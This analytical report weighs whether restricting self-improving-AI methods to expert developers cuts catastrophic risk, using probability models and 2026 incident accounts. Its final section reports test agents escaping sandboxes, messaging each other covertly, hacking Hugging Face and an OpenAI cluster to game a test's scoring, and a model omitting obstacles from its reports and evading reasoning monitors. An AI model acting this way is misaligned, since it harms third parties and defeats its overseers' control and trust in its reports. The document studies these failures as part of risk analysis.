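# Whether restricting access to methods for self-improving AI reduces catastrophic risk

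## Self-improving AI, its methods and the people who might build it

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems develop more capable AI systems, which are then better at that work. Some AI developers and researchers think it could end in catastrophe, meaning large-scale harm that is hard to reverse, at worst a lasting loss of human control over AI. Some of them conclude that only the developers best able to handle the techniques for self-improvement should have access to them. Whether restricting access would lower the risk depends a good deal on what the techniques are and how far the process has already gone.

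In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine that outdid people at all intellectual work would also outdo them at designing machines, since that is itself intellectual work. It could build a better machine, which could build a better one again, and "there would then unquestionably be an intelligence explosion". Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) quote that line in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* and dispute the word "unquestionably". Each improvement might be harder to find than the last, or the process might stall for lack of something the machine can't supply to itself, such as computing power.

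Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, restate Good's argument in terms of growth rates. Under exponential growth, the rate stays constant. If better AI speeds up the research that makes AI better, the rate rises with capability, and mathematically such a curve reaches infinity in finite time. Real systems hit frictions long before that, and growth slows into an S-curve. Nobody knows where the frictions start for AI research, because its automation has only just begun.

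### From fixing a draft to designing a successor

People use "self-improvement" to describe very different things, from a chatbot that rereads its answer and corrects a mistake to an agent that rewrites the software it runs in. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) classifies 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026, and its main distinction is between bounded self-refinement and open-ended improvement.

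In bounded self-refinement, a system improves against a fixed, external measure of success. For example, a model might rewrite a program until it passes tests it cannot alter. The process converges, and people can check the result. In open-ended improvement, the system also changes the measure or the machinery that does the improving, so there is no fixed external standard. Nearly all the papers in the survey study bounded self-refinement.

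Chen and colleagues also distinguish systems by who checks the work. In some, a person reviews every change. In others, including those in most published research, an automatic signal determines which changes are kept, while people audit the outcomes and control what goes into use. In the rest, the system generates, checks and applies its own changes without human review, which people in the field call "closing the loop".

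The survey describes the wider range using a sequence of stages from an essay by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Humans write all the code in the first stage. Next come chatbots that help with coding, then agents that write code by themselves, agents that delegate to other agents, and finally agents that design and train their own successors. Anthropic says that Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged as of May 2026, but that people still mostly choose which problems to work on. Newspapers tend to reserve the term "recursive self-improvement" for the final stage, as The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) does. The broad sense is more useful for judging access policy, since developers would want to withhold techniques well before any system could design and train its successor by itself.

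Chen and colleagues think evaluation holds back the self-improvement loop. Training a model on its own output works where a program can check the answers, as in code and mathematics, and works less well where it can't. Without outside feedback, language models largely fail to correct their own reasoning, and trying can make the answers worse. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their survey covers work inside the leading companies only through what those companies publish. This limits its use here, because a survey of papers is least likely to include the methods most worth withholding.

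### How far developers have come

The best outside assessment of one of those companies comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on 11 weeks of work with internal data, including scores for unreleased models, and on roughly 15 staff interviews. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. METR thought the true figure could be between 1.3 and 3 times, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reported. METR based its central estimate on Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores, which had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

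METR tentatively estimated that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, and it was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Anthropic told METR that the research speeds up mainly through people working with AI, not through AI working alone.

The doubling is some evidence of faster progress, but the estimate varies with the method. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 if other companies' models are included. Infobae lists further caveats from METR. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate real improvement, and progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look faster by comparison. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most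 informative, so outsiders have to take more on trust than METR would like. In Slack polls, staff reported that the newest internal model made them around 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence, and a company doesn't speed up by the same factor as its individual employees.

The 80% is less certain than the doubling. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, notes that researchers need computing power to test their ideas, and that this is a separate budget from the compute that trains the final model. He models software progress as proportional to (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45. With compute held fixed, doubling progress would take about three and a half times the labour. But a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to buy more compute for them, and once Tadepalli counts that purchase,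 AI's share of the acceleration falls below half. One could answer that AI prompted the purchase, so the split depends partly on how the purchase is classified. The split still matters for a policy on methods, because withholding a technique does not limit the progress that developers can make by buying more hardware.

Anthropic itself put the acceleration at 1.7 times in the system card for Haiku 5.5, the technical document released with the model. According to Infobae, METR's figure is higher because METR also counted newer models that Anthropic had not yet released.

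On 10 November 2026, Anthropic said in an amended share prospectus that it had met a threshold in its own safety policy. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that Anthropic counts the threshold as met when it observes or expects two years' worth of ordinary progress in a single year, provided that automation of research plausibly explains a substantial part of the speedup and the trend looks likely to lead to even greater acceleration. Anthropic based its finding on the expected performance of future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it has observed in current models. A day earlier, it had published an assessment of its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, and concluded with some uncertainty that this model did not meet the threshold. Anthropic has not said which future models it has in mind or how much acceleration it expects from them.

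Whether Anthropic's models had crossed the line was a close call even on past data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but describes it as plausible that they had already crossed the line. According to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic lean towards thinking they had not.

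### Whether the loop can feed itself

The company METR measured was also getting more of other inputs, so a doubled pace there does not establish an explosion. Good's question is whether the process would keep accelerating if those other inputs stopped growing. Cunningham and colleagues built a model of this case.

Their central quantity is algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the computing power needed to train a model to a given level. It rises when someone discovers a better algorithm. Existing algorithms affect the pace of new discoveries along two routes. They can make further discoveries easier or harder directly, and they can produce more capable AI, which then helps with the searching. The authors measure each link by its elasticity, the percentage change in an output when an input rises by 1%. Progress accelerates without outside help if

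*s* + (*c* × *r*) > 1

where *s* is the direct effect of existing algorithms on the pace of discovery, *c* is the effect of better algorithms on AI capability, and *r* is the effect of AI capability on the pace of discovery. Suppose *s* were 0.4. The AI route would then have to contribute more than 0.6, or growth would slowly fizzle out unless somebody kept adding researchers and hardware. Historical studies, of ordinary industries and of software, put *s* alone below 1. Everything therefore hangs on the AI route, and it is only as strong as its weakest link: if *r* falls because experiments are short of compute, a large *c* won't rescue the product.

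Cunningham and colleagues fit this to available data and find that the loop would sustain itself if each additional point on a standard capability index made AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate that the actual gain since coding agents appeared is 9%.

This is the best reason to doubt that a runaway process was under way in 2026, but its authors acknowledge that it's a back-of-the-envelope calculation. The 9% rests on engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, a kind of evidence METR found weak. It also dates from September, before METR published its findings on Anthropic's unreleased models, and the authors think the return has been rising. METR saw no bottleneck likely to stop progress over the following 12 months, though it changed its mind about particular bottlenecks several times and isn't confident. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*,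 the blogger thezvi concluded that what he called a naive extrapolation puts full self-improvement less than a year off. The gap between 9% and 15% is a decent reason to treat that extrapolation with caution.

### What an attempt needs

A restriction on methods would cover only some of what an organisation needs to build self-improving AI. "Methods" here means knowledge: published ideas, unpublished techniques, code, training recipes and the practical know-how to make them work.

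| Input | What it contributes | Does a restriction on methods touch it? |
|---|---|---|
| Ideas | Algorithms, training techniques, ways to organise AI researchers | Yes if unpublished; published ideas are out of reach |
| Code | Working software for training, testing and running agents | Yes, while it stays private |
| Know-how | Knowing which ideas work at scale and how to fix failed runs | Yes, but it lives in people's heads |
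| Trained models | The AI that does the research work | Only where the developer controls access and limits the help its models give |
| Computing power | Training, experiments, and running the AI researchers | No |
| Data | Material and tasks for training | Mostly no, apart from recipes for generating it |

Anyone who has a trained model's weights, the learned numbers that make it up, can run and alter the model. Some developers let anyone download the weights, and models released this way are called open-weight models. A company that offers its model only as an online service can refuse to help with certain kinds of AI research, but a developer cannot restrict how others use an open-weight model on their own machines.

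Methods and computing power partly substitute for each other, so the value of a secret method can be roughly measured in hardware. Genewein and colleagues estimate that algorithmic efficiency has historically grown about threefold a year, with some estimates for modern models nearer sixfold. At those rates, a developer using year-old methods would need roughly three to six times the hardware to train an equally good model. This estimate is crude because some techniques help only at large scale. But it shows why companies guard algorithmic secrets, which are unpublished techniques that get more capability from the same computing power. It also shows that a rich outsider can make up for lacking some of these secrets by buying more hardware.

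Most of that gain came from many small improvements, and only a little from famous breakthroughs. So self-improving AI may not depend on any single method that could be restricted. An outsider who obtains one technique gains only a little, and a company that wants to hold its lead has to keep hundreds of modest techniques secret.

### Experts, outsiders and the case for restriction

In this report, an expert developer is an organisation that trains frontier AI models and has dedicated safety and security staff. A less experienced developer is an organisation or person who could attempt self-improving AI if they had the methods, but who lacks that experience and staff.

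The line between expert developers and others is blurry, and not only in borderline cases. The definition combines two kinds of competence that don't always occur together: a company may train excellent models with a token safety team, and a university group may think carefully about safety without having trained anything large. A start-up full of people who left a frontier company has their know-how but no institutional record. Published work also contains very few fully closed self-improvement loops, so even the experts' experience is mostly with related tasks. Anthropic is an expert developer by any definition, yet Zinner notes that it told investors it had in the past failed to identify a significant acceleration in its own development until afterwards.

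The argument for restricting access is that self-improving AI could cause a catastrophe, that expert developers are less likely to cause one than others, and that keeping the methods from the others therefore makes catastrophe less likely overall. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, offered part of this argument when he defended the redactions in METR's report. In his statement, which ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reprints, he wrote that disclosure "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster" and would make the dangers worse. His point is about speed and would apply to careful and careless rivals alike. The full argument rests on four assumptions. First, outsiders must need the withheld methods and be unable to work them out or manage without them. Second, outsiders must be more likely than the experts to cause a catastrophe,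 or excluding them adds little safety. Third, developers must be able to withhold the methods for long enough to matter. Fourth, the side effects of restriction, including any effect on the behaviour of those who keep access, must be smaller than the gain.

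## How restriction changes the overall chance of catastrophe

A catastrophe caused by one developer would harm everyone, so what matters for policy is the chance that at least one developer causes one. That chance depends on how many developers attempt to build self-improving AI and how often those attempts end in catastrophe. Restricting access to methods mainly reduces the number of attempts, and a small model shows how much this can lower the overall chance.

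### Two groups of developers

Suppose there are n_E expert developers, and each fails catastrophically with probability f_E. There are also n_L less experienced developers, or outsiders. Each outsider makes a capable attempt with probability a, and an attempt fails catastrophically with probability f_L. An outsider causes a catastrophe only if it both attempts and fails, which happens with probability a × f_L. If the developers' results are independent of each other, the chance that nobody fails is the product of everyone's chances of not failing. The chance of at least one catastrophe is therefore

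1 − (1 − f_E)^n_E × (1 − a × f_L)^n_L

Restriction lowers a, the chance that an outsider makes a capable attempt. Suppose, purely for illustration, that four experts each have a 5% chance of failing, and that 20 outsiders each have a 10% chance of making a capable attempt and a 20% chance of failing if they do. Each outsider then has a 2% chance of failing overall. The four experts all avoid catastrophe with probability 0.95^4, about 81%, and the 20 outsiders all avoid it with probability 0.98^20, about 67%. Multiplying the two gives a 54% chance that nobody fails, so the risk is about 46%. If restriction cuts a from 10% to 3%, the risk falls to about 28%.

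| Chance that each expert fails | No restriction (a = 10%) | Leaky restriction (a = 3%) | Perfect restriction (a = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 46% | 28% | 19% |
| 20% | 73% | 64% | 59% |

Even a perfect restriction would not reduce the chance of catastrophe to zero, because experts sometimes fail in practice. When a is zero, the outsiders' part of the formula equals 1 and only the experts' part remains. Keeping methods from other people does not change that part.

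When experts fail 5% of the time, the leaky restriction raises the chance of avoiding catastrophe from 54% to 72%, cutting the risk by 18 percentage points. When they fail 20% of the time, it raises that chance from 27% to 36%, cutting the risk by only nine points. The chance rises by about a third in both cases, but it starts lower when experts fail more often, so the same proportional increase removes less risk.

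Even if the experts never failed, the unrestricted outsiders would still leave a risk of 33%. In the example where experts have a 5% failure rate, more care by the experts therefore could not reduce the risk as much as the leaky restriction does. If their failure rate were 20%, lowering it to about 14% would reduce the risk by as much as the restriction.

Nobody knows the real values, but published guesses about AI risk allow a rough check on f_E. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist, who in 2023 put the chance of a catastrophic outcome from AI at 20%, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who put it at 10–25%. Both estimates cover AI as a whole. If four equally risky experts were the only source of danger, an overall risk of 20% would mean a failure rate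 of about 5.4% for each of them. The 5% example is thus roughly in line with these guesses, while a 20% failure rate for each expert would imply a much higher overall risk than either man suggested. This only shows which failure rates fit the guesses, and the guesses could be badly wrong.

The number of outsiders is just as uncertain. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 study that found 72 research programmes on artificial general intelligence in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. If four of those were experts and 68 were outsiders, the risk without restriction would be 79% with the same 10% chance of a capable attempt per outsider, and 46% with a at 3%. But many of the 72 could probably never have made a capable attempt, so a should be lower when more developers are counted. The risk depends mostly on the expected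 number of capable attempts by outsiders, n_L × a. Twenty outsiders at 10% and 68 at 3% both give about two attempts, so both give a risk of 46%.

### How much worse the experts could get

The calculation so far assumes that experts behave the same with or without the restriction. Restriction might change how hard they race or how closely outsiders can check their work, and so raise f_E. The gain disappears when the risk with restriction and riskier experts equals the original risk. Writing f* for the experts' failure rate at that point,

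(1 − f*)^4 × 0.994^20 = 0.95^4 × 0.98^20

The 0.994 is an outsider's chance of not causing a catastrophe when a is 3%. Dividing by 0.994^20 and taking the fourth root gives

1 − f* = 0.95 × (0.98 / 0.994)^5 ≈ 0.885

so f* is about 11.5%. If the policy makes each expert more than about 2.3 times as dangerous, it increases the overall risk. The exponent 5 is the number of outsiders per expert, so the experts have more room to get worse when the restriction holds back many outsiders.

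The break-even failure rate also depends on how well the restriction works. It would be 8.8% if the restriction only lowered a to 6%, and about 14% if the restriction worked perfectly.

If the experts' initial chance of causing a catastrophe is 20%, an increase to about 25.5% would cancel the benefit of restriction. That is a relative increase of only about a quarter. The benefit is therefore easiest to cancel when the experts are already dangerous.

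### Why the most optimistic developer decides

The value of a might be high even among developers who mean well. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes one reason. When any one of many people can make something happen by acting alone, the decision falls to whoever is most optimistic about it.

In their model, N agents all want what is best for everyone. Each estimates the value of an initiative and goes ahead if the estimate is positive. Each estimate is the true value plus an independent random error. If the initiative is harmful, each agent has a probability p of overestimating its value enough to go ahead, and the chance that at least one does so is 1 − (1 − p)^N. Suppose the true value is one standard deviation of the error below zero. A single agent then goes ahead about 16% of the time. The chance that at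 least one agent goes ahead is about 50% with four agents and about 97% with 20.

None of the agents in the model is selfish, and their estimates are right on average. But whether anyone goes ahead depends on the highest estimate, and the highest of many noisy estimates tends to be too high. A commercial developer also has a financial reason to go ahead, which the model leaves out.

The outsiders who attempt self-improving AI will tend to be those who most underestimate its dangers, and they will probably take fewer precautions as a result. Their failure rate could therefore be higher than the average for all outsiders. Multiplying a by f_L in the catastrophe formula doesn't account for this.

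The unilateralist's curse is a reason to restrict access if an attempt to build self-improving AI would be harmful, anyone with the methods could make the attempt alone, and their errors in judging the harm are at least partly independent. It gives no reason to restrict a beneficial attempt, because with many agents, someone will go ahead even if a few are too cautious.

The unilateralist's curse is a reason to let fewer people decide, but not a reason to choose experts in particular. Bostrom and colleagues assume that the value of an initiative doesn't depend on who undertakes it. On that assumption, reducing the number of deciders from 24 to four lowers the chance of a harmful attempt from about 98% to 50%, whoever the four are. Letting only the tallest person decide would also remove the curse, though Bostrom and colleagues don't recommend it. An argument for choosing experts needs evidence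 that they fail less often.

The experts' judgement of whether to proceed at all may also be biased. Bostrom and colleagues point out that some agents are unable to act only because they thought the action was a bad idea and never developed the ability. A vote among those able to act would therefore lean towards the enthusiasts. This could well be true of developers with working methods for self-improving AI, since anyone who thought the project too dangerous had good reason not to start.

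### When the decision is whether to publish

Restriction depends on the decision of every developer that knows a method, because any one of them can publish it. Bostrom and colleagues open their paper with a similar example, in which scientists accidentally create an airborne form of HIV. Most of them want to keep it secret, but one disagrees and mentions it at a conference, and the details soon become widely known.

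Until the late 1970s, only four governments were thought to know how the hydrogen bomb worked, and all of them kept the mechanism secret. Staff at *The Progressive*, an American magazine, worked out the mechanism and published it because they believed secrecy was keeping nuclear policy out of public debate. They accepted that publication might help other countries build the bomb.

If four companies know a dangerous method, it stays secret only until the one most willing to publish does so, whatever the other three decide. Publication is also hard to undo. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) notes that nobody can recall copies of an open-weight model once people have downloaded them, and the same is surely true of a published idea.

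So those who want to restrict methods also have reason to want joint decisions about publication. In 1974, American microbiologists jointly agreed to pause research on recombinant DNA (DNA that combines material from different sources) until they could discuss its safety. The pause held until a conference at Asilomar in February 1975, where participants agreed on guidelines for continuing. Where agents can't talk to each other, Bostrom and colleagues suggest that each should demand a stronger case before acting. In their example, each agent should act only if the estimated value of acting exceeds 0.54 standard deviations when there are two agents, or 1 when there are four.

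Requiring everyone's consent would cause the opposite error. The most pessimistic developer would decide, and the group would withhold too much, including safety work that others could use. A majority vote avoids both errors because it follows the median opinion, and it did well in Bostrom and colleagues' calculations. But to vote, competitors would have to discuss the methods they are trying to keep secret.

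A blog post, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, objects that people acting alone have usually done good. It quotes Bostrom and colleagues' admission that their principle might not have improved history. Daniel Ellsberg's colleagues, for example, would presumably have voted against his leak of the Pentagon Papers, which showed how badly the Vietnam War was going. Bostrom and colleagues reply that successful mavericks may be easier to remember than harmful ones. They add that people in the past may have been too deferential, so a bias towards acting alone did some good. I think the objection is strong for ordinary research, where others can correct a mistake, but much weaker for a method that could cause a lasting loss of human control, because later successes couldn't make up for one such failure.

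### Failures with a shared cause

The formula multiplies probabilities, which is correct only if developers' failures are independent. *Safety Cases* (2024) calls this kind of calculation naive when discussing the many AI subsystems that a single company might run. People notice failed attempts and respond to them. If a company caught one system competently trying to copy itself to outside computers, it would watch similar systems more closely or shut them down. Similarly, a near miss at one developer might persuade the rest to stop, which would make the real risk lower than the formula gives. But that can happen only if failures come with a warning that other developers hear about.

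Failures can also share a cause. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) warns against treating safeguards as independent, since shared models, institutions or technical assumptions can make several fail together. Suppose all 20 outsiders would build on the same open-weight model, which has a 20% chance of containing a flaw that ruins every attempt. Each attempt is as risky as before, but now they all fail or all succeed. With 5% experts, the overall risk is about 33% without restriction and 26% with a at 3%. The restriction lowers the risk by seven percentage points instead of 18, because once one outsider has tried, further attempts add no new danger.

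In the extreme case where nobody can control a technique, restricting it to experts would not prevent a catastrophe, because their own attempts would be enough to cause one. Restriction helps most when outsiders fail for reasons that don't apply to the experts, such as carelessness or a lack of safety staff.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) models a network in which one developer's improvement makes others more productive, and some of the benefit eventually returns to the first developer. Small gains can then grow across the network even if they would die out inside any single developer. In the paper's simulations, moving from broadly competent AI to far more capable AI takes 2.8 years in an open network and 6.1 years among closed laboratories, even though Burtsev assumes that developers in the open network put in 20% less research effort.

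If that is right, withholding methods could slow the experts as well as the outsiders and give everyone more time for safety work. The formula would not capture this benefit because it holds f_E fixed. But Burtsev chose the strength of the links by hand to illustrate the mechanism, so the simulations are not evidence that real sharing is strong enough to have this effect.

### Risk that builds up over time

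The formula also covers only a single period, as though every developer made one attempt and the danger then ended. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) models the danger as accumulating month by month, so a 1% monthly risk gives about an 11% chance of catastrophe over a year. In his main scenario, AI research takes 18 months to go from automated engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, and three quarters of the danger falls in the last three months. A restriction that expires just before such a high-risk period would do little good, even if it had held for years.

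If the example's probabilities apply to each year and a is 3%, outsiders would take about three and a half years to create as much risk as they would have created in one year without restriction. The extra time could prevent a catastrophe or only postpone it, depending on how people use that time.

It is also easy to overestimate how much a restriction would lower *a*. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) is about the release of trained models, but its approach also applies to methods. It assumes that an excluded party has a constant chance per unit of time of finding an adequate substitute, through theft, independent work or a competitor's release. The probability of having one by time *t* is then 1 − e^(−λt), where λ is the rate of acquisition and the average wait is 1/λ.

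*a* would fall from 10% to 3% within a year only if no more than 30% of the outsiders who would have tried could obtain the methods in that year, which requires an average wait of about 2.8 years. In Commey's illustrative baseline, sophisticated adversaries wait about one year on average, so about 61% of them have a substitute by the end of the first year. At that rate, *a* would fall only to about 6%, and the overall risk would fall to about 36% instead of 28%.

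Commey mainly argues that withholding the methods delays only those who can't get them elsewhere. This matters because the formula treats all outsiders alike. Suppose five of the 20 are reckless and fail half the time, while the other 15 fail 10% of the time, which keeps the average at 20%. If the reckless five can get the methods elsewhere and the restriction stops almost all the others, the average a can still fall from 10% to 3%, but the overall risk falls only to about 38%. Counting the developers a policy has stopped could therefore make the policy look much better than it is.

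### More competitors, and the first to succeed

The experts' failure rate may depend on how many competitors they have. In Gan's illustrative calculations, the chance of catastrophe is 53% with two racing laboratories, 75% with three and 81% with four or five. The whole increase comes from laboratories speeding up, because in his model extra laboratories add no danger if everyone keeps to the same pace. If restriction keeps a new rival from reaching the frontier, it might therefore lower both a and f_E. This applies only to outsiders who could plausibly threaten the leaders' position, and most of the 20 in the example probably couldn't.

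The formula is also too pessimistic if one success protects against later failures. Gan assumes that the danger ends once a developer has a highly capable AI under control, for instance because that AI can help make its successors safe. Outsiders who had not yet tried would then add little or no risk, so a restriction that delayed them long enough would work as well as one that stopped them.

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) summarises an extreme version of this idea, a 2016 model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman in which the chance of disaster depends only on the level of safety of whoever wins the race. With the example's failure rates of 5% for experts and 20% for outsiders, a 10% chance that an outsider wins gives a total risk of 6.5%. Perfect restriction would lower it to 5%, a reduction of only 1.5 percentage points. If outsiders won half the time, the risk would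 be 12.5%, and perfect restriction would lower it by 7.5 points.

How often outsiders would win depends partly on whether taking fewer precautions makes a developer faster. *To regulate or not* (2019) uses game theory to model AI races. In its model, a larger group of developers is more likely to include an unsafe one, which then wins. If real races work this way, restriction is more valuable than a comparison of today's leaders and followers suggests. But an outsider who needs the experts' methods to compete at all probably starts well behind, and would have to gain enough speed from cutting corners to catch up.

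## Failures by expert developers

No expert developer has yet caused a catastrophe with self-improving AI, so nobody can estimate f_E, the chance that one will, by counting catastrophes. But experts have had smaller failures. In 2026, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' computers during tests. Specialists have also been building small self-improving programs since the late 1970s, and several reported faults they hadn't foreseen. How much we can learn about f_E from these cases depends on how soon the experts noticed the failures and what kept the damage small.

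### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The test, ExploitGym, measures how well a model can break into software. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), each agent ran in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer. OpenAI had tested the sandbox and expected it to keep the agents off the internet and apart from each other. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI left off several safeguards that its public products have. It also did not run the system that checks models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour.

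METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reported that about 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages anyway. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files in five days, and about 700 joined the attack. Most of the agents that looked for a way to cheat had tasks that were unintentionally impossible to solve. OpenAI later found that its models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks the agents discussed.

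OpenAI had several chances to notice. The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report on the incident.

| Date (2026) | What the agents did | What OpenAI knew or did |
|---|---|---|
| 12–26 May | Left each other messages during training, and later reached the internet | An internal team saw some of both in late May |
| 26–27 June | Gained administrator rights over an internal service | An alert led staff to the message board, and the on-call team advised that the test could continue |
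| 4–7 July | Overloaded the service until it failed | Found the administrator-level break-in, repaired the service and resumed testing |
| 8–13 July | Set up a new message board, reached the internet again and broke into Hugging Face | Did not detect the attack |
| 19–20 July | Gained administrator control of an OpenAI research cluster | Received an alert, investigated, and linked its agents to the attack a day later |

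The alert of 19 July came almost ten weeks after the first message in May, 11 days after the agents got back onto the internet, and eight days after they entered Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face had noticed the intrusion sooner. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, it disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, and OpenAI named its own models five days later.

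According to OpenAI's later account, its monitoring raised an alert in June, about a day after the agents gained administrator rights and two weeks before the attack. Staff traced the alert to the message board but misjudged it, let the test go on, and didn't pass on what they had learned. When the service failed a week later, the leaders handling the outage did not know that the board existed or why it mattered. The Washington Post's *AI models are breaking out of their cages. Their creators are scrambling* (2026) had reported that OpenAI's staff did not notice for weeks, which seems too simple given OpenAI's account.

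The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face said that the only customer content they accessed was five datasets apparently linked to the tests, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. OpenAI reported no effect on its own customers. The loss of the research cluster may be more serious, since it was OpenAI's own equipment. According to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell said that OpenAI had lost control of "a big chunk" of its computing infrastructure, whereas OpenAI describes administrator access to one cluster.

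The damage was small compared with what the agents could have done with that access, mostly because they were only trying to pass a test. OpenAI thinks they were mainly looking for solutions online, while METR thinks they mainly wanted to learn how the scoring program worked. Within hours of setting up the message board, they had worked out how to produce the correct answers, but they expected the scoring program to check how they had got them. OpenAI's version did not check this, so the attack gained them nothing. Some agents refused to take part, and a few tried to stop others from moving private data. The attack wound down when many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July, and METR doesn't know why so many ended then. OpenAI had not yet noticed the attack, so its incident response did not end it.

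METR's evidence on the agents' behaviour is unusually direct, because OpenAI shared about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning. But three investigators had only six days on OpenAI's premises, and they relied heavily on AI agents to read the material, though they describe such agents as often unreliable. OpenAI could also redact non-public information, and the investigation did not cover the earlier training incidents.

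By 23 July, OpenAI had reported shutting down all work involving the family of models behind the attack, though it found and shut down one more version on 29 July. It also paused some training of models intended for release. It now requires monitoring of a sufficiently capable model's written reasoning whenever the model uses tools in training or evaluation. OpenAI says its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. But it improved its monitoring with hindsight, so this result may overstate what a monitor would have caught in July.

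### Other incidents in 2026

OpenAI's agents had also accessed Australia's Medicare portal in June. OpenAI knew of this in August but did not report it to the Australian government until 10 September. In the weeks between, OpenAI gave no warning to the people best placed to check for damage. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. He claims that OpenAI's models accessed non-public data on Australian government websites, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. No court has ruled on the claim.

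Anthropic's failures had a more ordinary cause: configuration errors had left its Claude models a route to the internet. The models' instructions described their targets as simulated, but TechRadar's *When AI finds the path you didn’t know existed* recounts how the models gained unauthorised access to three real organisations. Anthropic disclosed this on 30 July, and the faulty tests dated back to April, so the earliest breach may have gone unnoticed for about three months. Anadolu Agency reported at the time that one of the models had made a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. Anthropic said in August that it had halted external cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

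OpenAI's agents had got around barriers, whereas Anthropic's may have roughly followed their instructions. Better model training might have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, but it would not have corrected Anthropic's network settings. An expert developer has to get both the training and the network settings right, and f_E includes errors in either.

OpenAI had another failure on 20 September, after it strengthened its security. During a training run, an agent left its sandbox and reached an outside chatbot. California alleges that OpenAI detected this within minutes, but that nothing stopped the run automatically and it continued for another two hours until human reviewers stopped it. In August, OpenAI had said that staff should pause an activity if they could not show within 30 minutes that a severe alert was false. If this alert counted as severe, stopping the run took about four times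 as long as that rule allowed.

OpenAI then paused training of its most capable models for the second time since July (Parekh, 2026, *AI*). It also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. This time OpenAI found the fault before the model reached the public, and shelved the model because of it.

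OpenAI later released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. Thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that in OpenAI's own tests, the model was similar to GPT-6 Astra on most measures of alignment, but more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. In some tests it was also better at evading monitoring of its written reasoning, one of the main safeguards OpenAI extended after July. Monitors could still catch certain attempts at sabotage or escape when they also saw the model's actions. GPT-6.2 Astra has these weaknesses even though it can do a good deal of AI research, and it is the first model OpenAI has released that meets its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement.

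Experts also make mistakes in checking their safeguards. Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 that for eleven months it had missed a gap in its classifiers, the programs that screen a model's use for dangerous content. It raised its estimate of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons as a result, though the estimate stayed at or below "low", according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic's previous report, from February, had put the catastrophic risk from its models automating research at "very low". METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* argues that Anthropic did not adequately support that conclusion. The risk may still have been very low.

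### When training reinforces a fault

None of the 2026 break-ins happened in a closed self-improvement loop, but the attack on Hugging Face originated partly in training, where a system changes in response to its own results. OpenAI found that during training, one agent told to recreate a piece of software had obtained the hidden original and copied it. The agent received a high reward, so training reinforced the behaviour. Complex cheating and unauthorised messages between agents became more common over a training run that contributed to the model behind the attack.

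A similar fault would be more dangerous in a self-improvement loop, where developers would have to find it before the next model inherited it. OpenAI did not find this fault in time. The unauthorised messages began in May, and when OpenAI stopped work on the model on 25 July, it also had to stop training and running models derived from it.

Attempts to fix one fault can create another. On 18 November, OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, although it never ran them. OpenAI suspects that the behaviour came from training the model to resist prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text the model reads.

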